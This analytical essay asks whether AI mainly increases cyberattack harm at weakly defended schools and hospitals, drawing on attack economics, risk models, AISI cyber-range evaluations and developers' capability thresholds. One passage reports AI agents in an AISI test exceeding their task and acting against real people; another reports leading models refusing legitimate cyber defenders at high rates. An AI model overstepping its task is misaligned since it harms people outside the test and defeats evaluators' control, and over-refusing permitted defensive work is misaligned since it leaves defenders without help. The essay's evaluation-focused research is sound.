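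Attacks also fail, and the formula can allow for that. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026), which treats attackers and defenders as players in a game, gives the condition for a single attack:

b × (1 − d) > c

In this formula, b is the money a successful attack brings in, d is the chance that the defence stops the attack, and c is the cost of trying. At a cost of $8,000, attacking the school never pays, however bad its security. At $1,000, it pays unless the defence works at least 80% of the time, so a school that was once safe because attacking it was unprofitable would now need effective defences.

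Carlini and colleagues point out that an unreliable model is still useful to a criminal. If 10% of attempts fail because the model reported a flaw that doesn't exist, the attacker loses only about 10% of the value. Attackers also have to weigh the risk of prison, which Murphy and Stone expect AI to reduce.

The attacker in the Carlini paper is a capable criminal group of the kind that already runs ransomware or large phishing campaigns. The paper therefore predicts more attacks on small victims, but not that beginners will carry them out. It also assumes that AI would hardly help the best-resourced attackers, which was reasonable in May 2025 but much less so after Claude Mythos Preview.

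A gang with limited time will also favor the victims that earn it the most per day, so it may pass over a profitable one. Suppose the school brings in $4,000 for two days' work and a medium-sized company brings in $80,000 for ten. The company is worth four times as much per day, so the gang will keep attacking companies for as long as it can find them. That would leave the schools to attackers who can't break into a company, or to those whose AI needs hardly any supervision.

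### Why criminals may not change their habits

In their RUSI commentary, Will Lyne and Jamie MacColl doubt that criminals will take up AI just because it is available. Most criminals copy what already works, and they innovate when better defences or other measures reduce their profits. Poorly defended organisations are so common that difficulty breaking in has never limited ransomware. When the Cl0p group used one flaw in the file-transfer program MOVEit to take data from over a thousand victims, it showed signs of struggling to manage them all, so an easier way to break into another thousand would have been little use to it.

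The history of ransomware also fits poorly with a move towards small victims. Ransomware became a large business in the late 2010s without much new technology. Criminals made more money largely by running each attack by hand and by switching from many individuals, who could pay little, to organisations, which could afford larger ransoms.

Older research on cybercrime also found that collecting money was harder than launching attacks. According to *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026), a handful of banks processed the vast majority of purchases from spam emails, and criminals could not replace those banks as easily as they replaced websites. Ransomware gangs have less trouble collecting money because they take cryptocurrency. They still have to read what they stole and persuade each victim to pay, and AI can help with both. RUSI reports that a group called FulcrumSec used a language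 model to search stolen data for leverage during a negotiation.

So the reply to Carlini and colleagues is partly an agreement, because they also expected AI to tailor demands to each victim, which raises p in their formula. The disagreement is mainly about whether criminals have enough reason to change. That may depend on how many victims keep paying, and the share who pay has been falling in Semperis' survey. If it keeps falling, RUSI's reasoning implies that criminals will start to experiment more.

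### Schools that cannot pay

If a school has no money for a ransom, p is close to zero and even a very cheap attack loses money. This is the best economic reason to expect criminals to pass schools over, but attackers may not find out that a school can't pay until they have already locked its computers. The school's data may also be worth something to other people, as the later extortion of PowerSchool's school districts suggests.

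RUSI reports that a criminal marketplace called Leak Bazaar opened in March 2026 to make money from data stolen in ransomware attacks. There is plenty of such data to sell, since British police found in 2024 that the LockBit group had kept stolen data even when victims had paid. If such markets last, an attacker could profit from a school that never pays a ransom. Lyne and MacColl think making money from stolen data is one of the more likely uses of AI, though they have seen little evidence of it on a large scale.

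A criminal's profit is also a poor measure of the harm to victims. Suppose an attacker spends $200 on each of 100 schools and locks the computers of all of them, and one school pays $50,000. The attacker makes a profit of $30,000, and the 99 schools that paid nothing have also lost the use of their computers.

### Nine scenarios and five levels of attacker

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to quantify AI's effect. It applies the four-factor formula for harm to nine kinds of attack. It labels attackers OC1 to OC5, where OC stands for "operational capacity".

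| Level | Attacker | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | An amateur with several days and up to $1,000 | Redirecting invoice payments through deceptive emails |
| OC2 | One to three people with about $10,000 | Stealing data with bought passwords; stealing passwords to sell |
| OC3 | About ten experienced people with up to $1 million | Knocking services offline; ransomware at a small firm; ransomware at a large firm |
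| OC4 | Leading hacking institutions, such as state units | Sabotaging a smaller electricity company; sabotaging a larger one |
| OC5 | The most capable states, on their top priorities | Spying on a weapons maker |

Typical victims in the OC2 scenario of data theft with bought passwords include health care providers and educational organisations, and the PowerSchool theft is one of its examples. None of the nine scenarios involves a beginner using ransomware against a hospital or school, the case most relevant to the claim about poorly defended institutions.

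The model divides each attack into as many as 14 stages, such as getting in, running code and spreading to other machines. An attack succeeds only if every stage does, so its chance of success is a product:

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each p is the chance of completing one stage after completing those before it. For ransomware at a small firm without AI, the researchers estimate these chances at 60% for getting in, 50% for running code, 70% for gaining wider permissions and 65% for spreading. With the remaining stages included, 6.4% of attempts succeed. Ten groups each make 200 attempts a year, and each success does about $0.8 million of damage, so the total harm is about $102 million a year.

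The model can also be used to estimate when attacking schools for ransom would be profitable. It assumes that 30% of victims pay, which makes the average ransom across all successful attacks $165,000. An attempt therefore earns about $10,600 on average (6.4% of $165,000). If only 3% of schools paid, and paid as much as firms do, an attempt on a school would earn about $1,060. Attacking schools for ransom would then be profitable only if AI brought the cost of an attempt below that amount.

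The team asked 43 cyber security experts to help estimate the effect of AI, and nine agreed. The experts judged, for example, how many groups would attempt this kind of attack if AI could solve a given hacking problem. They gave a best guess, the highest and lowest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and estimated again.

Each expert gave about 50 estimates for a single scenario, ransomware at a small firm. For the other scenarios, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. The team then drew values at random from the estimates many thousands of times to produce a range of possible totals for each scenario.

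### Which attackers gain most in the model

The model has two settings for AI. The first represents the best systems of October 2025, and the second represents an AI that can solve every problem in both hacking benchmarks the team used. With the 2025 AI, expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios. It rose most in invoice fraud by amateurs, but Murray and colleagues otherwise found no consistent pattern by level of attacker.

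Harm fell in two scenarios, ransomware at large firms and espionage. The simulated experts suggested that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. Their ranges also tended to be narrower than those the researchers had used for the world without AI. Leaving out the highest values lowers an average, so some of the fall is probably an artefact of the method.

The researchers call the increase in the number of attacks "volume uplift":

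volume uplift = (attempts per actor with AI × actors with AI) ÷ (attempts per actor without AI × actors without AI)

The modeled effect of AI was largest for amateur invoice fraud and for data theft with bought passwords, the scenario that includes schools and health care. In the data theft scenario, the AI of 2025 did not improve the chance of success, so the model predicts more thefts like the one at PowerSchool mainly because more people would try. These results give some support to the claim, though the victims in that scenario also include banks and law firms.

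The paper's most complete figures are for ransomware at small firms. The AI columns below show the simulated experts' most likely values, with the 5th to 95th percentiles in brackets.

| Ransomware at small firms | Without AI | AI of October 2025 | AI that solves both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Attempts per group a year | 200 | 215 (71–588) | 250 (72–712) |
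| Total harm a year | $102m | $103m ($9m–$1.7bn) | $196m ($30m–$2.9bn) |

The most likely volume uplift is about 1.3 with the AI of 2025 and 2.2 with the stronger AI. The total harm figures of $102 million at baseline and $103 million with the AI of 2025 are not directly comparable, because the first comes from simple multiplication and the second is the peak of a very lopsided distribution whose average is much higher.

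The ranges are very wide; with the AI of 2025, the top of the range for total harm is about 200 times the bottom. Some of this uncertainty is about how much ransomware there is, so the effect of AI is probably less uncertain than the totals. Even so, the $103 million figure would be misleading if quoted without its range.

No single factor explains the added harm across the nine scenarios. Because the factors multiply, the researchers divide the increase between them using logarithms:

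contribution of a factor = log(value with AI ÷ value without AI)

In the table's last column, for example, the extra groups account for 72% of the increase in attacks, and the extra attempts by each group account for 28%. The number of attempts per attacker was not the main cause in any of the nine scenarios. The simulated experts thought that attackers who tried more often would be more likely to get caught and would lack the infrastructure to continue. This fits poorly with the 2025 extortion campaign, in which AI mainly let one criminal make more attempts.

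### Moving up to larger victims

If AI makes attackers more capable, those who now settle for small victims may move up to larger, richer and better defended ones, which is the opposite of what the claim predicts. Murray and colleagues call this "target uplift".

Economics gives a good reason to expect AI to lead to more attacks on large companies. Suppose a large company would pay a $1 million ransom, but attacking it takes $1.2 million worth of expert work. If AI cuts that cost to $300,000, a gang makes $700,000 from one attack. It would need to attack 175 of the schools in the earlier example to make as much.

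To look for target uplift, the researchers compared how attackers of the same level fared against a small and a large version of the same target. The small firms have 75 to 250 employees, and the large ones have revenues of $250 million to $1 billion. With AI, more groups attacked small firms, but the number attacking large firms hardly changed. Successful attacks increased a lot at small firms and modestly at large ones. The model therefore shows no clear target uplift for ransomware, and its results are consistent with the claim that the extra harm falls on smaller victims.

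The results for electricity companies are mixed. AI increased the number of attackers going after the larger company relative to the smaller one, especially at the stronger setting. But successful attacks rose more at the smaller company. (It isn't very small, with about 500,000 customers, so this says little about a rural water utility.)

I would be cautious about treating this as evidence against target uplift, and the researchers themselves call for more direct modelling.

 

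The estimates for large firms come from the simulated experts, who may have underestimated how much AI can help skilled attackers. The method also can't measure what would be the most dramatic form of target uplift, in which people attack a kind of target they never attacked before. If no beginner has ever attacked a large hospital chain, the number without AI is zero, and the method would have to divide by zero.

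### A newer model that seems to favour the claim

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much harm a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add if anyone could use it. It starts from an estimate in *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, and divides this among five tiers of attacker, from low-skill criminals to states.

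| Attackers | Harm a year without AI | Added by AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two lowest tiers | $260bn | $49.65bn | 19% |
| Middle tier | $150bn | $18bn | 12% |
| Two highest tiers | $90bn | $0.25bn | 0.3% |

Low-skill attackers cause nearly three quarters of the added harm in this model, but that is weaker support for the claim than it seems, because Anterola and colleagues describe this dominance as a modelling choice. They set the figures for each kind of attack so that the total came to $500 billion, and they assumed that AI would hardly help with the most sophisticated attacks. In their model, 20% of existing attacks with zero-days succeed, but only 1% of the extra ones that AI makes possible do. They reason that AI would draw less skilled people into such attacks and that most of these people would fail.

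Anyone who holds the rival view would reject that assumption. AI would have to increase the harm done by the two highest tiers by 55%, instead of 0.3%, for them to add as much harm as the two lowest. That is a large increase, but the model contains no evidence against it.

Low-skill attackers also don't attack only weak institutions. In the model, about $34 billion of the $50 billion in harm they add comes from stolen accounts and fraudulent payment emails, which can affect almost anyone. Ransomware at small and medium-sized organisations adds $8.25 billion, less than the $12 billion that the middle tier adds through ransomware and similar attacks on large enterprises.

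The result also depends on defence, because the model leaves out any help AI gives defenders. If defensive AI prevented three quarters of the added harm from the two lowest tiers, those tiers would add about $12 billion, and the middle tier's $18 billion would be the largest share.

### How well experts can estimate these numbers

Murray and colleagues can compare human experts with simulated ones only for ransomware at small firms. The two groups' estimates of the chance of completing each stage differed by less than 6% on average. They differed much more on quantities such as the number of attackers, for which the simulated experts' values were up to 70% lower. Overall, the humans expected a far larger increase in harm, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

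The humans estimated only that one scenario, so every comparison between amateurs and expert attackers depends on a single language model's estimates. If the model underestimates AI's help to one group more than to the other, the ranking could change.

The human experts also had trouble. One expert's figure for a world with AI was a third of their figure for the same world without it, apparently because they overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer regardless of how difficult a problem the AI could solve.

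Their disagreements about newcomers are more useful than their numbers. Whether AI brings in many new attackers depends on who is right, which averaging the opinions doesn't settle. Some thought the main barrier to becoming a ransomware affiliate is not technical, since LockBit asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others replied that newcomers could work alone with old, freely available ransomware, although victims may be less willing to pay a criminal with no reputation.

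*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, records similar doubts about whether formal methods of gathering expert opinion suit such a new and technical subject. Few people know enough about both AI development and the risks in question, and a larger panel doesn't help if none of its members has that knowledge. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recruited a larger panel of 272 experts from 37 countries, but asked them about 24 broad areas of AI risk, not the stages of a cyberattack.

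### Outdated benchmarks

The estimates depend on two benchmarks, Cybench (a set of hacking exercises) and BountyBench (a set of real software flaws). In October 2025, the researchers based their setting for current AI on scores of 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. Anterola and colleagues report that the best Cybench score was about 93% by July 2026.

The results for the AI of 2025 are therefore out of date, and the stronger setting is probably the better guide to the present. Even that setting may be too low, because GPT-6 has since beaten AISI's hardest simulated network and the model has no setting for AI that goes beyond its two benchmarks. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, although the model's largest increase was in fraud by email.

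### Money and deaths

Murray and colleagues count harm only in dollars. They estimate that a successful ransomware attack on a small firm does $815,000 of damage, with $165,000 in ransom and $650,000 in recovery costs. The $500 billion baseline has the same limitation. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* divides it into about $200 billion of losses to individuals, $200 billion of losses and response costs for businesses, and $100 billion of spending on defence.

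Counting deaths would greatly increase the estimated damage from attacks on hospitals. Neprash and colleagues' results imply roughly one extra death among Medicare patients per attack. If each death were valued at $10 million, the damage from an attack would rise from $0.8 million to $10.8 million, about 13 times as much. If only a quarter of those patients would otherwise have survived the month, counting only their deaths would still raise the damage to about four times the original $0.8 million.

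This would shift the estimated harm towards hospitals, but not towards schools, where attacks rarely endanger anyone's life. It could also add to the harm from the most advanced attacks, since a long power cut can kill people too. In the human experts' workshop, one argument for expecting higher ransoms was that AI might lead to "nastier" ransomware that threatens to harm patients. The model would include the larger ransom, but not the harm to patients.

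## What AI developers and governments test for

AI developers and some governments test new models for hacking ability, and a worrying result can delay a model's release. If AI does most harm by helping people attack poorly defended institutions, these tests should show when that danger grows. One of the best-known government tests comes fairly close, but its designers have since moved on to harder targets.

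### A weakly defended test network

In April 2026, Britain's AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on a cyber range, a simulated computer network for studying attacks. The range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

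With 3 successes in 10 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 7% to 65%. In May a newer version of the same model finished 6 times in 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, but chance alone could easily produce that difference. A better sign of improvement is that the newer version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial equipment and which the earlier version had failed to complete.

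AISI limited its April conclusion to "small, weakly defended and vulnerable" systems to which someone had already gained access, because the test range lacked protections that well-run companies have. The range had no defensive tools, nobody monitored it or responded to the intrusion, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off an alarm.

As in Sperisen and colleagues' test, the lack of defenders matters less for a rural hospital than for a bank. The model's head start is also fairly realistic, because criminals can buy access to an organisation. The range measures the skill needed to turn that access into control of the whole network, which beginners can't buy as easily.

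In this test, however, AISI's researchers directed the model, not a beginner, and they let it process up to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt. A beginner would have to get access to such a model, pay for it and recognise when it had gone wrong.

AISI wrote that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the most capable models, so it planned harder ones. Harder ranges make sense for tracking the best models, but the easy ones are still useful for assessing the risk to hospitals and schools, because they could show when cheap and freely available models become able to complete them too.

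Open-weight models are the obvious ones to monitor because anyone can download them and run them without the developer's controls. According to The Decoder, AISI estimates that they trail the best closed models in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. If that lag held, a downloadable model able to finish The Last Ones would have appeared between August and November 2026. AISI cautions that its estimate does not predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps in ability.

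### Harder networks and active defenders

AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and, unlike that range, no route that the designers left open on purpose, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

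| Range | Defences | Takeovers of the whole network |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | None active | Mythos Preview 3 of 10, newer version 6 of 10; GPT-5.5 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | None active | Newer Mythos Preview 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Automated controls, but nobody responding | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11 completed runs; GPT-5.6 Sol none |

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. News reports stressed its fastest run, in which it broke in after 5 hours and 18 minutes. The cost may matter more than the time. In the risk model by Murray and colleagues, an attempt on a school would earn about $1,060 on average if 3% of schools paid a ransom, so an attacker who could get access cheaply would still profit after spending $168.

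Criminals can't get this result simply by paying for the public version, because AISI switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that a setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, so they effectively started with a foothold. The next version of the range will test breaking in separately from moving around inside, which would help judge the claim about beginners.

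AISI said in April that it would test models against active monitoring and real-time response. It does not seem to have published results yet, but other researchers have. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), AI attackers succeeded in 41 to 100% of cases on undefended networks. Their success rate fell to between 0 and 55% when the researchers added AI defenders. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) found that AI attackers often set off decoys and left warning signs when facing defences.

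Both studies predate GPT-6 Astra, so attackers and defenders may both do better today. The results suggest that institutions with no monitoring are much less protected than those that have it. But *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* found that models running on an organisation's own computers could defend it competently. A hospital could use such a model without sending patient data to an outside company, but it would need someone to set it up.

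Making tests more realistic can also make them more dangerous. During a cyber evaluation that AISI reported in August, AI agents with internet access went beyond their task and acted against real people. AISI had given them access to match the tools of a real attacker. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most work around the start of October with tighter controls on internet access, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The Zero Energy models had no internet access. Restricting access is sensible, but it may cause tests to underestimate what an attacker with an ordinary connection could do.

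Some tests focus on advanced exploits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes challenges based on real software and hardware, without planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the "elite" category. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American assessment, includes a benchmark that tests whether a model can build a complete exploit for a given flaw. These tests are directly relevant to the rival view, but a model could get much better at attacking schools with unpatched software without scoring any higher.

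### The attackers and targets in developers' thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or hold a model back. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compiles the cyber thresholds in developers' published policies as of January 2026.

| Developer and level | Attacker | Target or type of attack |
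|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Not specified | "Reasonably hardened targets", or finding and exploiting flaws useful in real operations |
| OpenAI, Critical | The model, with little or no human help | Hardened critical systems or other hardened targets |
| Anthropic | Not specified | "Sophisticated destructive" attacks on any target |
| Google DeepMind | Not specified | High-impact attacks that add harm "at severe scale" |
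| Amazon, Critical | Moderately skilled, with undergraduate-level knowledge | Software with new, high-value flaws |
| Microsoft, High | Low to medium skill | Highly disruptive attacks, including on critical infrastructure |
| Microsoft, Critical | Low skill, or expert and well funded | Major flaws for the first, hardened targets for the second |
| Meta | Not specified | Fully patched company networks, well-secured popular software, or victims of mass scams |
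| G42 | Not specified | Secured or unsecured targets, if the damage could be critical |

Microsoft's thresholds come closest to the claim about poorly defended institutions, since they mention attackers with little skill and, at the High level, critical infrastructure, which in the United States includes health care. G42, an Emirati AI company, is the only one in the table to mention unsecured targets. Meta, by contrast, assumes a target company that has installed every security fix and uses two-factor login, a standard many hospitals would fall well short of.

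OpenAI's phrase "reasonably hardened targets" comes from the High threshold in its April 2025 framework. A model can also reach that threshold by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws, whatever the target. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so the new version may not keep the phrase. The Critical threshold still referred to hardened systems and targets when OpenAI described its preparations for releasing Astra.

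Whether a model crosses a company's risk threshold depends largely on how the company interprets its own wording. Google DeepMind's threshold, for example, does not define how many closed hospitals would amount to "severe scale". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' policies against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept.

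Those scores depend on the researchers' choice of criteria, and they measure companies' written policies, which may differ from what the companies do. But vague wording can make a policy harder to enforce. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published policy, but it is hard to prove that a company has broken a promise to prevent "severe" harm if nobody has defined the word.

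### Whether thresholds at hardened targets come too late

A model that can take over a well-defended network can almost certainly take over a poorly defended one, but the reverse isn't true. If a developer adds safeguards only after its model succeeds against hardened targets, the model may help people attack hospitals and schools for months before then. A threshold based on finding new flaws could cause the same delay, because most attackers rely on old ones.

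AISI's ranges suggest how long that gap might be. Mythos Preview took over The Last Ones, a weakly defended network, in April 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every attempt at Zero Energy. A developer relying only on Zero Energy would therefore have seen no reason to restrict GPT-5.6 Sol, three months after a rival's model took over The Last Ones.

GPT-5.6 Sol could not beat AISI's hardest test, but OpenAI still restricted it. OpenAI had already rated the model High, the lower of the two thresholds in its *Preparedness Framework*. Under that framework, the company does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks.

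The highest threshold gave some warning in 2026, which also counts against the simplest version of the worry. OpenAI said in August that Astra might have reached this threshold, called Critical. A month later, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks comparable to the record number of software fixes. The NCSC did not report "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks until November, and it dated that rise to September.

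The NCSC attributed the lower cost of these attacks largely to hacking software that attackers combined with cheap open models, or with access bought from illegal resellers. It added that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and that the tools gave them no ability a typical attacker would have lacked (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). A threshold for OpenAI's newest model has no effect on less capable models that criminals can already download. Richard Horne, the NCSC's head, had similarly warned earlier that month that the danger came from weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for too long and that attackers could now exploit on a much larger scale (Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

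Some of the rise may be due to investigators getting better at recognising AI. But if the rise is real, developers' thresholds are poorly designed to catch this kind of harm, because it grows through more and faster attempts, none of them sophisticated.

### The case against lower thresholds

Almost any useful tool would cross a threshold set at weak targets. Free scanning programs have helped beginners find unpatched computers for years, and the NCSC notes that the software used in the recent attacks was designed for authorised security testing. A hospital technician checking for old flaws asks a model for much the same help as a criminal trying to break in.

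Stricter limits on AI models could weaken the institutions they are supposed to protect. By August 2026, many defenders were already facing high refusal rates from leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI responded by offering vetted defenders a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a reasonable compromise for a company with a security department, but a school with only one technician may never apply.

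Some developers already compare a model's help with what attackers can get elsewhere, and the same approach could avoid part of this problem. Amazon counts only help "beyond other publicly available research or tools", and Meta asks whether an attack would cost much less than services on the black market. A threshold for poorly defended targets could likewise measure how much more a beginner achieves with the model than with a rented kit. Ordinary tools would not cross it, because they would be the baseline.

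If such a threshold were crossed, a developer could also respond without refusing more requests, by watching more closely for accounts that target many unrelated organisations, as in the 2025 extortion campaign. A hospital technician has little reason to do that. A criminal who attacks one school at a time would be harder to distinguish from the school's technician, and account monitoring doesn't cover models that people run on their own computers.

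### Updating an estimate of risk

A threshold based on a test score leaves out how many people will use the model to attack anyone and how much damage they will do. Jackson and colleagues propose estimating the risk itself with a Bayesian network. This is a diagram of uncertain quantities, with arrows showing which ones affect which others and a probability attached to each connection. When new evidence arrives, the probabilities change according to Bayes' rule:

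P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) ÷ P(E)

Here H is a hypothesis and E is the evidence. P(H) is the chance that the hypothesis is true before anyone sees the evidence.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model has a 20% chance of greatly helping beginners attack hospitals. If it does, they carry out 20 extra attacks a year, and if it doesn't, they carry out 2. The expected number is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 2, or 5.6 extra attacks a year.

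The model then takes over a weakly defended test network. This is 90% likely if it greatly helps beginners, but still 45% likely if it doesn't, since the model might work only for the experts running the test. The chance that it greatly helps beginners rises to:

(0.90 × 0.20) ÷ (0.90 × 0.20 + 0.45 × 0.80) = 33%

Next, records show a rise in attacks on hospitals. Such a rise is three times as likely if the model greatly helps beginners (60%) as it is if the model doesn't (20%). Finally, a trial with beginners finds no clear benefit from the model. That result is four times as likely if the model doesn't help them much (80%) as it is if the model helps them greatly (20%).

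| Evidence so far | Chance that the model greatly helps beginners | Expected extra attacks a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 5.6 |
| Model takes over a weak test network | 33% | 8.0 |
| Attacks on hospitals rise | 60% | 12.8 |
| Trial finds no clear benefit to novices | 27% | 6.9 |

If the developer had promised to act at 10 expected extra attacks, the test alone would not have triggered action, but the test and the hospital records together would have. The trial would then have brought the estimate back below the limit. A threshold of this kind can account for harm at weak institutions, and the estimate measured against it can fall when the evidence is reassuring. The developer could also express the limit in deaths, using the figure of roughly one additional death among Medicare patients per attack from the study by Neprash and colleagues.

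The arithmetic treats the three pieces of evidence as independent. If publicity about the test made hospitals report more attacks, the rise in reported attacks would be weaker evidence than it appears, and a fuller network would need an arrow between the test and the rise. The bigger difficulty is setting the probabilities, since even the experts Murray and colleagues consulted disagreed widely.

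Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that Bayesian networks have important limitations and don't propose a particular threshold. They apply the method to phishing, where they consider AI's effects on the quality, targeting and volume of messages, as well as countermeasures. Including countermeasures is a good idea because AI could double the number of deceptive emails without doing more harm if filters stopped the extra ones. People using the method must also write down their assumptions, so a critic can see which assumption led to a high estimate.

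### Testing the steps that hold criminals back

Lukošiūtė and Swanda make a more basic criticism of cyber evaluations, arguing that evaluators must combine tests of what a model can do with evidence about whether criminals would adopt it and what they would gain. The models they tested as hacking assistants seldom refused and were moderately accurate, but Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk as only moderate because the help gave attackers little practical advantage.

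The rating dates from early 2025 and is out of date because models have improved enormously since, but the argument still applies. A model that does well on a test may add little harm, as with phishing, while a modest improvement at one step could greatly increase the number of successful attacks if that step had been stopping most would-be attackers.

After RAND's trial, Aguirre and colleagues asked for tests of "bottleneck" tasks, the stages where an attacker is most likely to fail. Suppose a beginner has a 90% chance of completing each of the first four stages of an attack and a 5% chance of completing the fifth. Multiplying these chances, as Murray and colleagues do, gives the whole attack about a 3% chance of success (0.9⁴ × 0.05). Raising the first four chances to 100% would increase that only to 5%, while raising the fifth to 50% would increase it to 33%. An average score across all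 five stages would barely show this difference, because it would rise by 8 points in the first case and 9 in the second.

AISI's average of 22 steps out of 32 is useful for comparing models, but it gives every step the same weight, whether or not criminals find that step difficult. Spreading through a network would be a good step to score separately, because beginners can't easily buy help with it. A sudden rise in the number of banned accounts that had used a model to spread through networks would also suggest that beginners had got past this bottleneck.

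### Using records of real harm

Test results would reflect harm better if researchers weighted them by the damage a successful attack does, which is one of the four factors in Murray and colleagues' formula. Suppose a new model raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points on a network like a small firm's and by 5 points on one like a hospital's. A successful attack does about $0.8 million of damage at a small firm, and about $10.8 million at a hospital if one counts a death at $10 million. The model then adds $160,000 of expected harm per attempt at the firm and $540,000 at the hospital, even though it raises the chance of success four times as much at the firm. The weights would be controversial, and they would need adjusting for how many attempts each kind of target attracts, but an unweighted score in effect gives every target the same weight.

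The test networks could also resemble the victims more closely. The Last Ones and Zero Energy both imitate companies, but designers could draw on surveys of rural hospitals and British schools that already describe which protections these places have and lack. For a hospital test network, the number of days staff go without records and machines would measure harm better than the number of steps an intruder completed, because losing them puts patients at risk. Designers could also use the network to find out which cheap defences shorten the outage. Hospitals would probably value that more than a ranking of models.

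Researchers have to test low-skill attackers to find out whether they benefit from AI. Microsoft's thresholds depend on how much a model helps someone with little skill, but AISI's range tests include no such people. Trials with novices are slow, but they could be much smaller if agents now help as much as Sperisen and colleagues' results suggest. If an agent raised novices' success on an attack from 10% to 50%, about 40 participants would usually be enough to detect the increase. A developer or government could repeat a trial of that size every few months with the same tasks.

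Incident records would show whether the predicted harm happens. To test whether it is worst at poorly defended institutions, the records would need to include the type of victim, the evidence that the attacker used AI, how the attacker got in and how long services were down. The NCSC's warning of a marked rise covers organisations "across multiple sectors", which is too broad to test this.

Even good records show a rise in attacks late, because yearly numbers vary by chance. If American hospitals still suffered about 12 recorded ransomware attacks in a normal year, a single year would need about 20 to stand out clearly. By then there would have been eight more attacks than usual, and probably about eight more deaths among Medicare patients.
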